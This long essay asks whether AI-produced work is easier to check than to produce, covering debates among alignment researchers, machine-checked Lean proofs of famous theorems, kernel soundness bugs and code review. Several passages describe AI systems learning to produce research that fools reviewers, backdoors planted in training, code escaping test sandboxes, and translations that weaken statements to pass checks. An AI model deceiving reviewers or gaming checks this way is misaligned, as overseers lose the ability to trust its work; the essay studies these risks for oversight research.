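Wentworth thinks that in most fields the hard part of expert work is knowing which questions to ask and what to pay attention to. A checker needs that knowledge as much as a producer does. Someone objected that a person with no hacking skill can still see whether a hack works. Wentworth answered that a good hacker also cares whether other people can understand the code and modify it later, and an outsider wouldn't think to ask about that.

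Christiano has said there is basically no question that recognising a good cipher is easier than designing one. Another participant replied that before anyone could design AES, a widely used encryption standard, cryptographers had to learn which attacks a cipher must withstand. He guessed that learning this took about ten times as much effort as designing AES once they knew it.

Both can be right, because the checking ratio depends on what the checker already knows. Suppose that learning the field takes 100 units of effort, designing a cipher takes 10 and checking a finished design takes 2. A trained cryptographer has a checking ratio of 2/10, or 0.2. A beginner has to learn the field before doing either job, so her ratio is 102/110, or 0.93. Many people who will receive AI work lack the training that Christiano's mediocre theorist already has.

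Wentworth argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) that buyers miss faults all the time. He expects that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find a fault he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. For example, he has often sat at desks where the chair and screen positions bent his neck awkwardly. He adjusted without thinking, his neck hurt later, and he had to investigate to find out why. Because buyers don't notice such faults when they choose a product, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

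Commenters replied that they can tell whether a water bottle is watertight or a pepper grinder grinds pepper, though they couldn't make either. One said that when he learns more about popular products, he mostly discovers clever features. Wentworth agrees that every product has some qualities that are easy to check, and that buyers can usually get those. He doubts that these include everything the buyer cares about.

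Leike agrees with Christiano, but he describes the same problem in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). People can't test nutritional supplements without expensive laboratory equipment, and many supplements contain contaminants or less of the active ingredient than the label claims. Smartphones are better partly because buyers can compare them and read reviews.

Wentworth's evidence also doesn't distinguish buyers who couldn't recognise a fault from buyers who weren't told about it. Wentworth says that engineers often know what is wrong with the products they work on. In those cases somebody has already done the checking, and one honest reviewer could pass the result on to thousands of buyers. His argument is stronger for custom work, such as a report for a single client, because no other buyers share the cost of an expert review.

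### A refrigerator, a connector and some code

One commenter asked Wentworth whether he still believed P and NP differ. He said he probably did, but that most real-world problems are outside NP, and gave several examples.

A buyer who wants the refrigerator that best fits his long-term values can't write a formula that is true only of that refrigerator. An AI system could give him a supposed proof that a certain refrigerator is best, but he couldn't check it, because he doesn't understand his own values well enough to tell whether the proof describes them correctly.

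Another commenter replied that this isn't a computational problem. Counting the settings that satisfy a 3-SAT formula is probably outside NP, but trying every setting would work, however slowly. Nobody can describe even a slow method for choosing the best refrigerator. If Wentworth could write a simple function that scored refrigerators, he could score every model and buy the one with the highest score, so the problem would be in P. The commenter is right, so complexity theory doesn't support either side, but the buyer still has no way to check the proof.

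The refrigerator example is also a poor comparison between checking and producing, because an adviser who recommends a refrigerator doesn't know Wentworth's long-term values either. Much of the difficulty comes from asking for the best model. To confirm that a model is the best, he would have to compare it with all the others, which is the same work as choosing one himself. But he could confirm in a few minutes that a model fits his kitchen and budget.

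Wentworth also imagines 100 workers who build an expensive product together. The product works only if every worker does the job correctly, and they can't afford to test the whole thing repeatedly. One worker makes a backup connector. The product fails at launch, and he can't tell whether the connector was to blame.

He learns little about his connector when the whole product fails. If each part independently has a 99% chance of working, the product has a 37% chance, and a failure raises the probability that his connector was faulty only from 1% to 1.6%. The usual remedy is to test the connector before assembly, as Christiano's condition about good tests suggests. That requires a specification, and someone has to know what the connector will go through in use.

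In the last case, Wentworth has outsourced part of an app. The contractor sends back a large chunk of C code, and Wentworth wants to check that it does what he intended and has no security holes. Formal verification tools can prove that a program meets a specification, but he says writing the specification takes at least as much work as writing the code. He also expects that a security expert would distrust the assumptions behind the proof.

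How much work a specification takes depends on the task. A sorting program must output exactly the items in its input, in sorted order. That specification is one sentence long, while a fast program that meets it is much longer. But some clients can't say what they want from an app until they have tried a few versions, so no specification exists when the code arrives. An AI system can draft one, but then the client has to check the draft.

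### Easier than producing, or easy enough

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that Wentworth's post argues against the wrong claim. Christiano says that checking is easier than producing, while Wentworth's household examples show only that checking isn't easy. For Shah, hidden faults in his refrigerator would matter to the argument only if making a better refrigerator from scratch were easier than finding the faults.

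Shah is right about the logic, but people who depend on AI often need the stronger claim. If a report takes 1,000 hours to write and 100 hours to check, the checking ratio is a favourable 0.1, but a reviewer with five hours still can't check it. The ratio also means little to a client who could never have written the report. She needs to know whether she can check it well enough to rely on it.

Whether work is easier to check than to produce can depend on what the reviewer is judging, even for the same few hundred lines of code. A programmer in the same discussion said that when a colleague takes over in the middle of a task and writes the next step, he would often rather have written it himself. He can review a finished pull request much faster than he could have built it. But he often can't tell whether the feature was worth building without knowing the plan for the whole project, and it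 may take months of use to find out. He would also rather decide the company's overall direction himself than judge somebody else's decision.

Some critics accused Wentworth of concluding that "most important properties are hard to check" from the fact that "some properties are hard to check". He answered that his case about AI risk needs only one important property that is hard to check. If people can readily buy every property they can check, any essential property they can't check becomes the main obstacle. This is a good argument when the property is essential. In ordinary work, a missed fault may do so little harm that the work is still worth having, as with a chair that causes a sore neck. Wentworth is thinking of AI systems that might deceive their developers, where he believes one missed fault could be fatal.

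### Producers who want to mislead

A fault in honest work can also go unnoticed for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood published a map on which Kempe's method fails. A dishonest producer can search for mistakes that are this hard to notice. One participant in the 2022 debate argued that checking what a liar says can be harder than finding out the truth without his help.

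Christiano answered with the example of a company that tries its hardest to make a computer chip people will think is useful. The company will typically end up making a useful chip, because a convincing fake would be much harder to make. Even if it did make a fake, recognising a correct explanation of what was wrong with the chip would still be much easier than making it.

The first part of this answer depends on what the buyer tests. Speed tests make it hard to sell a slow chip as a fast one. But a fast chip with a hidden circuit that leaks passwords can pass the same tests without its maker faking anything.

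The second part holds for flaws that somebody can demonstrate. Anyone could try Kempe's method on Heawood's map and watch it fail. Similarly, the laypeople understood the malicious C programs once someone had explained them. The second part is less convincing for flaws that are a matter of judgement. If a critic says that an experiment on a small AI model reveals little about large ones, experts may understand her and still disagree. The checker also has to recognise false accusations, and a dishonest critic could make any number of them.

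None of this rules out remaining flaws, but reviewers can estimate how many they miss by planting some themselves. If they catch all of 300 planted flaws, chosen at random from some category, they can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1% of flaws in that category. This estimate doesn't cover other categories, so a producer who wants to mislead the reviewers will use flaws from one of those.

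In a 2022 essay, Leike gives the example of a backdoor, a hidden weakness that an attacker can exploit later. Someone who controls only the random numbers used to train an AI model can plant one, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will miss it in the training code. Leike adds that if code might try to break out of its test environment, the reviewer can't safely run it to see what happens. In that case, rewriting the program from scratch might be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

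Wentworth's objection about tricks that people can't recognise even with help is partly right, because a lack of known examples is weak evidence that there are none. But this doesn't show that such tricks exist, and many would eventually have visible effects. The crypto exchange FTX looked like an excellent investment until its collapse in 2022 made its problems obvious to everyone. The objection therefore applies best to faults that take a very long time to show.

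In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) propose experiments with non-experts on tasks that only experts can judge. If non-experts often failed to recognise a real flaw even after an expert explained it, experts would have reason to expect the same trouble with AI systems that know more than they do.

A producer can mislead a reviewer without intending to. A comment on Leike's proposal *A minimal viable product for alignment* points out that if an AI system learns to produce research that looks promising to reviewers, it also learns to produce research that fools them. Suppose a system writes 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are sound. The reviewer approves all the sound ones and 90 of the others. If training makes the system write only proposals like the 190 that passed, the approval rate rises from 19% to 100%, but only 53% of the proposals are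 sound. More training on the same reviewer's verdicts can't correct this, because he already approves every proposal.

Wentworth drew a stronger conclusion from the same idea. He argued that, of all possible ten-page documents that look like good alignment proposals, only a tiny fraction are good. Christiano replied that the same argument would imply that almost all persuasive work by humans is bad, which he considered only partly true. He also found it implausible that a reviewer's skill would make no difference until it was nearly perfect.

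Christiano's argument is stronger, because neither people nor AI systems pick at random from all the documents that would persuade a reviewer. The deciding factor is how a producer arrives at its proposals. Wentworth himself made the related point that human authors can examine their own reasoning and trust the process that led to a proposal. A reviewer who sees only an AI system's finished document can't examine the reasoning behind it.

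### Handing alignment research to AI

In the 2022 essay, Leike supports his plan to have AI do alignment research by pointing to ordinary jobs and academic review. Companies spend far less effort evaluating employees than the employees spend working. If those evaluations were worthless, he argues, companies that skipped them should be doing better.

Leike's academic example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that has sent some papers to two separate committees. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them. At that acceptance rate, 77% agreement means that the second committee would reject 46% of the papers the first accepted. The reviews do contain information, but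 Leike claims only that they show how easily people can judge whether a paper belongs at NeurIPS.

He also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to do, humans would be in trouble even without AIs doing the research. A person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, so every developer would have to solve it again. One reply was that people are more likely to be convinced too easily, by informal arguments with hidden flaws. Another was that readers trust human researchers to be trying to solve the problem. Their proposals contain mistakes, but seldom ones chosen to fool reviewers.

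*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* objects that alignment research is currently difficult to evaluate, even if AI help may change that. In his essay, Leike concedes much of this for theoretical work, since alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece is real progress.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), explains why researchers agree about some of this work and not the rest. He sorts research by how people can evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate aims to improve a number, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text. In what he calls normal science, people have to interpret results, but they can run more experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual research they can do neither in time, so they have to judge the work by thinking and arguing about it. His main examples are philosophy and futurism,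 where disagreements tend to persist. Relativity doesn't count as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions.

Much alignment research is normal science. For example, researchers trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways too. Anyone with the equipment can repeat the experiment. Other questions are conceptual, such as which dangers to expect from future systems, or whether the available evidence as a whole shows that a new model is safe to release.

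Carlsmith would first automate experimental work, then use it to find better ways of judging conceptual work. He suggests a test in which physicists who don't know string theory try to reproduce the field's latest results by working with an AI system that hasn't seen them. He admits such tests are harder to design for philosophy, where experts agree on fewer answers.

He also points out that people rarely judge work entirely on its own. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi partly because she doubts that the suspect could have made it up. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. Likewise, a manager's review may catch a programmer's accidental bugs but not deliberate ones, which is good enough as long as she has reason to trust the programmer. With AI systems, that trust has to come from studying their behavior and internal workings.

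The boundary between experimental and conceptual work isn't sharp. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes looking up how long certain neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed after release. The published numbers differed widely, and somebody has to work out which measurements answer the question. Carlsmith replied that experimenters do need to interpret their results, but can keep testing their interpretations. In the same discussion, somebody asked how to tell whether an AI system that produces checkable insights is also missing many others. This is Wentworth's worry again, since a reviewer can't check for an omission that wouldn't occur to her.

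In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith still holds that successful alignment may require a lot of conceptual research. Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, is more hopeful about avoiding the difficulty. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports that his team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria and made little progress. But he says researchers have found ways to measure progress in many areas of alignment, and that decisions requiring research taste take up only a small fraction of their time. They could also let AI systems try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results. He expects alignment researchers to understand the work of a human-level AI researcher, because it is in their own field.

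Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, doubt that the hard judgements can be separated so neatly from the rest of the work. Even a routine experiment involves many small decisions. For instance, an AI doing the research might give a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, and a reviewer might not look for it. In most fields, later work exposes such errors. But if this one led developers to release a dangerous system, they might discover it too late.

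The paper also considers how reviewers combine results. Suppose that ten studies each double the odds that a new model is safe, and that the odds started even. If the studies are independent, the probability that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that they all rely on one theory of how AI models behave, that there is a 10% chance the theory is wrong, and that the studies provide no evidence if it is. The probability that the model is unsafe is then about 5%, roughly fifty times as high. A reviewer could check each of the ten studies separately and find no mistakes.

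## Checking proofs by machine and reading what they claim

Checking a proof requires much less of this judgement, because each step either follows from the earlier ones or doesn't. Human readers can still miss a faulty step, as they did for 11 years with Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem. According to Klowden and Tao's *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026), referees of papers longer than a hundred pages don't always check every line unless the result is important. Otherwise, they rely heavily on whether the argument has the right "smell" to an experienced reader.

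More refereeing doesn't always settle whether a proof is correct. In 1998 Thomas Hales completed a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Twelve referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but couldn't check all the computer calculations. Hales then led a project to write out every step in a form that a computer could check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, says this took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines of code. The four-colour theorem got a computer-assisted proof in 1976 but a formal check only in 2005, according to *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*.

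Klowden and Tao estimate that translating a written proof into a formal language takes a person five to ten times as long as writing it, so formal checking was rarely practical. In 2026, AI systems began to do the translating. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude worked largely on its own to produce a complete formal proof of the theorem in 11 days, and wrote 13 million lines of code.

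### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant such as Lean needs a formal statement and a proof of it. The statement is code with an exact meaning. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The line compiles because it is a well-formed statement, but nobody can prove it because it is false. Klowden and Tao point out that an AI system could instead prove its negation, and so produce a formally correct "proof" that Fermat's Last Theorem is false.

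The proof is usually much longer than the statement and records how the statement follows from axioms and earlier theorems. In Lean, a theorem of the form "if A, then B" acts as a function that turns a proof of A into a proof of B. For example, applying the theorem that every multiple of 4 is even to a proof that 12 is a multiple of 4 gives a proof that 12 is even. If the producer supplies a proof about 16 where the step needs one about 12, Lean reports an error. A long proof contains millions of such steps, and checking it means confirming that each step is given the proofs it needs.

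In *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe the proof assistant's design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. Neither the AI that wrote a proof nor the software that helped it needs to be reliable, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. The proof is a certificate, like those that define the class NP.

Lean's kernel accepts axioms without proof, and three are standard. Under propositional extensionality, two statements are equal if each implies the other. The axiom of choice lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection. The third lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, as one object. A producer can add more axioms, including one that asserts the theorem itself. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", for gaps the writer means to fill later. A command that lists the axioms behind a theorem reveals both added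 axioms and uses of "sorry".

Most mathematical work in Lean builds on Mathlib, a shared library with more than 700 contributors. Hales counts nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in it.

### Checking 17 million lines in a day

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had refuted the Jacobian conjecture in July, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every input where the zeta function equals zero has real part 1/2, apart from the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of 175,187 files of Lean code, called modules, which contain 17,374,215 lines according to pengowray's *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*.

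The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applies four criteria from the Xena post, which had appeared eight days before the proof:

1. The formal statement expresses the theorem that mathematicians mean.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that statement and not a different one.
4. The proof is valid.

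The statement was the easiest part because it already existed. In Mathlib's definition, every complex number s where the zeta function is zero must have real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or has the form −2(n + 1) for a natural number n. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the n + 1 makes the exceptions of this form begin at −2. The definition excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but a Lean function must return a value for every input. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described this work in a refereed journal 16 months earlier, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

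Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published his checks on the day of the release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC. His copies of the Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte, which ruled out a doctored definition. The axiom audit showed that the proof's five main theorems, including one that extends the result to related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

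The third criterion needs its own check because a producer can give any statement a famous name. Community members wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two programs then compared that statement with the one Alpöge's code proves, and they matched exactly.

For the final criterion, Sutherland exported the proof to a 62-gigabyte data file. The file contains no executable code, so a malicious program hidden in the source couldn't interfere with the checkers that read the file. Other checkers checked the compiled modules one at a time.

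| Checker | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel, module by module | Accepted all 175,187 modules | Finished about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust | Accepted the exported proof | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, a formally verified kernel | Accepted the exported proof | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, another kernel, module by module | Accepted all 175,187 modules | Finished about 21:55 UTC |

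Five modules exceeded lean4lean's default limit on computation and passed only after Sutherland raised it. Older versions of con-leche and its sister program con-ron returned no verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition used in the proof. Lean's kernel, which can use only one thread on the exported file, was still running that evening. By the next day it had accepted the file too, according to the communities' statement.

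Reading the proof at ten seconds a line would take about 48,000 hours, or 24 years of full-time work, and ten seconds is rarely enough to follow a line of mathematics. Dozens of people reported compiling the proof within the first day. If fifty of them had each spent ten hours, their total would be about 1% of the reading time, and nearly all of it would have been spent repeating the same checks for extra certainty.

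Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and so did the number theorist Michael Rubinstein in a separate check at the University of Waterloo. Claude only operated the checkers, so it was not judging its own proof, and anyone can run the same programs on the same files.

Computing power can be a bigger obstacle than human time. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

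A shorter proof of the same five theorems followed on 25 November. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite the original in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run. The theorem statements were identical to the old ones, so nobody had to review them again. At ten seconds a line, this version would take about five working weeks to read.

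### When the check confirms something else

The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually favourable case, since experts had already agreed on its formal statement. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes the general problem by distinguishing the claim an author states in a paper, the artefact the computer checks (such as a piece of Lean code), and the verdict the tool reports (such as "proof accepted"). A proof assistant makes the verdict on the artefact very reliable, but it can't establish whether the artefact matches the claim. With the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, a correct verdict about the code would be no evidence about Fermat's claim.

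In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. According to the Xena post, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with verified code could easily have assumed it did.

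An expert can usually judge a short statement by reading it, but the work grows when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't have. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Reviewing them at one minute a line would take about 93 hours, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully.

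He considers the proof's existence the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right. If the code defined one of the listed groups incorrectly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But this reasoning only rules out errors that make the statement false. A definition that let too many groups onto the list would instead make the theorem weaker and easier to prove.

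A machine-checked proof can also prove the right theorem by a different argument from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Lean accepted that proof although the written one was still wrong.

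They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI announced in September that solutions to these equations can break down in finite time, and published a paper and a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it proves something weaker. Another bound has a different form and a different proof in the Lean code.

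Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. The mismatch is harmless for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. It matters to a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative lemma in her own work, because nobody has checked that lemma by machine, so she would have to read its proof herself.

Training and prompting an AI system to produce code that compiles can make it more likely to alter the argument or statement it is translating. If the written argument has a gap, the quickest way to pass the check may be to replace the argument or weaken the statement. Another AI reviewer may not notice, and its agreement is no evidence of a faithful translation if both systems misread the text in the same way. Eigner and colleagues cite a 2026 project that translated 26 textbooks into Lean and relied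 mostly on other AI systems to check the meaning. The result contained many incorrect statements.

One test they propose is to change a condition in the formal statement and run the proof again. Suppose a paper's theorem applies only to odd numbers. If the proof still works after someone removes that condition, the code never used it. This may be a harmless generalisation or a sign that the code is about something other than the paper's theorem, and a person has to decide which.

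Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the general problem is even harder than deciding whether programs halt. As with the halting problem, this result concerns the worst case, and an expert can still check an ordinary theorem. But nobody can build a translator that gets every text right.

Mathematicians have begun to organise this work. In *Palomar*, Tao (2026) announced a registry of mathematics verified in Lean, meant to help readers who can't tell for themselves what a collection of Lean code proves. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) worry about the definitions that future statements will depend on. They favour large-scale formalisation but warn that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage.

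### Bugs in the checkers

A proof checker's verdict can be wrong if its kernel has a bug. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI help. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it.

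de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what went wrong. Leonardo de Moura is the creator of Lean. When the kernel processed a certain kind of nested definition, it dropped some parts before checking them. A producer could hide an invalid expression there and use it to prove "False", a statement that is never true. Every other statement follows from False, so the same trick would have "proved" the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines. Kiran Gopinathan isolated the bug on 28 July, and the developers had a fix ready within an hour of his report.

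A week-old version of the independent checker nanoda had also accepted the disproof. It checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, and the disproof exploited both flaws. When a producer looks for a fault that gets past both checkers, their miss rates can't simply be multiplied. If each checker missed one faulty proof in a thousand, both would miss one in a million only if their misses were independent.

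Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, concluded in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that second checkers may not be worth much. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through. Within days, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI produced evidence against this view. He used an AI system specialised in security to find several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, a second checker, caught every one.

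The software around the kernel can also mislead people. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in how Lean splits strings of text. Because of the bug, Lean displayed blue check marks beside a tiny, meaningless proof of the theorem, although the kernel's logic was sound. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, the version that compiled the Riemann proof. A clean compilation was therefore weaker evidence than it appeared, and the separate checkers mattered.

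Lean's developers responded by building kernels that come with their own proof of correctness. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, started on the problem in late July, and Claude wrote and verified a kernel called con-leche under his close supervision. Its proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems it accepts has a model in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. No collection containing a proof of False has such a model, so if set theory is consistent, con-leche's algorithm can never accept one. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche is also faster than the official kernel and checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

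Anyone relying on con-leche must still trust Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof about it, and the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program, since a compiler fault could produce a wrong verdict. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The two programs rely on different compilers, so the same compiler fault is very unlikely to affect both.

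In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. The new kernels make such exploits less of a worry for the Riemann proof, since a false proof would have had to pass both verified and unverified checkers. Size may be the harder problem. One Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines, and de Moura reports proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines, which the current method of running external checkers can't handle.

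### Proving that software is correct

Con-leche is itself an example of software that people can rely on without reading its code. The specification takes the place of the theorem, and the kernel checks a proof that the program meets the specification for every possible input, which no number of confirmed bug reports can guarantee.

AI systems can now write both the program and the proof. In *Lean*, a talk given in March, de Moura (2026) reported that a general-purpose AI with no special training in proving theorems had converted zlib, a C compression library, into Lean and proved the result correct. Nobody had expected this to be possible yet.

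A customer reading such a proof still has to judge the specification. For a compression program, one obvious requirement is that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original. But a program that copies every file unchanged also meets this requirement. The customer has to add that the output follows the standard format, and perhaps that typical files become smaller, which requires deciding which files are typical.

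This specification is still much shorter than the program, as it was for sorting. Wentworth's objection that a specification takes as much work as the code is more convincing for a payroll system, where most of the code is rules about overtime, pensions and exceptions. A complete specification has to state the same rules. If writing and reviewing the specification takes as long as writing the program, the checking ratio for the first version is at least 1.

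A specification can still save time over later releases, as long as the requirements stay the same. If they change every month, someone has to revise the specification every month.

An existing program can sometimes serve as the specification. Con-ron was required to follow con-leche's algorithm, so nobody had to describe from scratch what a correct kernel does. The same approach could suit a company that wants to move an old program to a new language without changing its behaviour, though any mistakes in that behaviour would carry over.

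The successes so far come from work with unusually clear requirements. Compression formats have published standards. Con-leche could build on Mario Carneiro's existing mathematical model of Lean's logic, and Breitner, an expert, supervised closely and had already abandoned one design. These cases show that AI can supply long proofs when the goal is exact, but they are weak evidence about work for clients who find out what they want by trying the product.

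### Correct proofs that nobody understands

A mathematician can be certain that a theorem is true without knowing why, and this sometimes happened before AI. Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about a difficult proof of his own, so Johan Commelin led a team that checked it in Lean. According to a Lean (2026) presentation, the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

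Whether someone needs to understand a machine-checked proof depends on what they want from it. Some fast tests for prime numbers are guaranteed to work only if the Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. A programmer who uses such a test needs to know only whether that hypothesis has been proved. But a mathematician who wants to apply the proof's methods to another problem has to understand how they work, and checking the proof with a kernel doesn't give her that understanding.

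Klowden and Tao write that a good written proof explains which step matters most, why the author tried it and where else it might apply. An AI system that learns only to produce formally correct proofs may leave all of this out. They call such proofs "odorless" because a reader gets none of the usual clues about which ideas are important.

In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists made a related complaint about AI companies that treat famous open problems as benchmarks. Terence Tao, one of the signatories, published their declaration on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). According to a Chinese news report, *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (Liu, 2026), the medallists argue that solving a problem is both a means to understanding and an indicator of it. After a solution appears, mathematicians give talks on it, discuss it privately and simplify it until students can learn it from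 a textbook, and some ideas take decades to become widely used tools. The medallists fear that companies that mass-produce answers will damage this process.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects the objection to look weaker over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that standards of understanding and proof have always changed. No one person could fully absorb even the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A whole community may have to interpret what AI produces, and he doesn't think that is necessarily bad.

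Nguyen may be right that mathematicians will adapt, but he still assumes that people will do the interpreting. The Riemann proof gives an early idea of how much work that is. By 22 November, the day after the communities certified the proof, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems. It covers only the original hypothesis and reduces the central inequality to 13 smaller statements, none of which it fully proves.

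## Checking code by running tests and reading changes

Most programs have no formal specification like the one for con-leche, so developers check changes to them by running the code and reading it. A change usually goes through five checks before it reaches users. Teams put the quick automatic ones first so that reviewers don't spend time reading code that doesn't run.

Suppose an online shop wants orders of $100 or more to ship free, but an AI agent writes a rule that covers only orders above $100. The shop would then wrongly charge for shipping when a customer spends exactly $100.

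The compiler translates the program into instructions that a computer can run. It rejects code that uses a misspelled name or adds a date to a price. It accepts the faulty shipping rule because the rule is valid code, even though it implements the wrong policy.

Automated tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected answers. Tests with orders of $50 and $150 would pass despite the fault. A test at exactly $100 would expose it, but only if the test's author had understood the policy. An agent that misread the request could write the same mistake into both the program and the test.

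Static analysis tools examine code without running it. They look for general kinds of fault, such as a password left in the source or a calculation that could divide by zero, and they can reach parts of the program that no test runs. But they can't detect that the shop meant "or more", because nothing in the code shows it. Even when checking for division by zero, these tools must miss some faults or raise some false alarms, for much the same reason that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

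A human reviewer can compare the change with the request and ask about things nobody wrote a test for, such as whether the $100 includes tax. But she might overlook a missing equals sign, particularly among 800 lines.

The last check is a staged release, in which the team gives the new version to a small share of customers and watches for problems. This tests the program under real conditions, but it exposes only faults that occur often enough to be noticed. If 500 orders a day go through the new version and one order in 10,000 comes to exactly $100, there is about a 5% chance that the fault affects anyone on a given day. Even when it does, the program doesn't crash, and the customer may never complain.

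### Changes that pass the tests and still aren't good enough

AI developers often score coding agents by tests alone, because a computer can run them as often as the developers like. One widely used benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, takes 500 real problems from open-source Python projects and counts each one as solved if the agent's change passes the tests.

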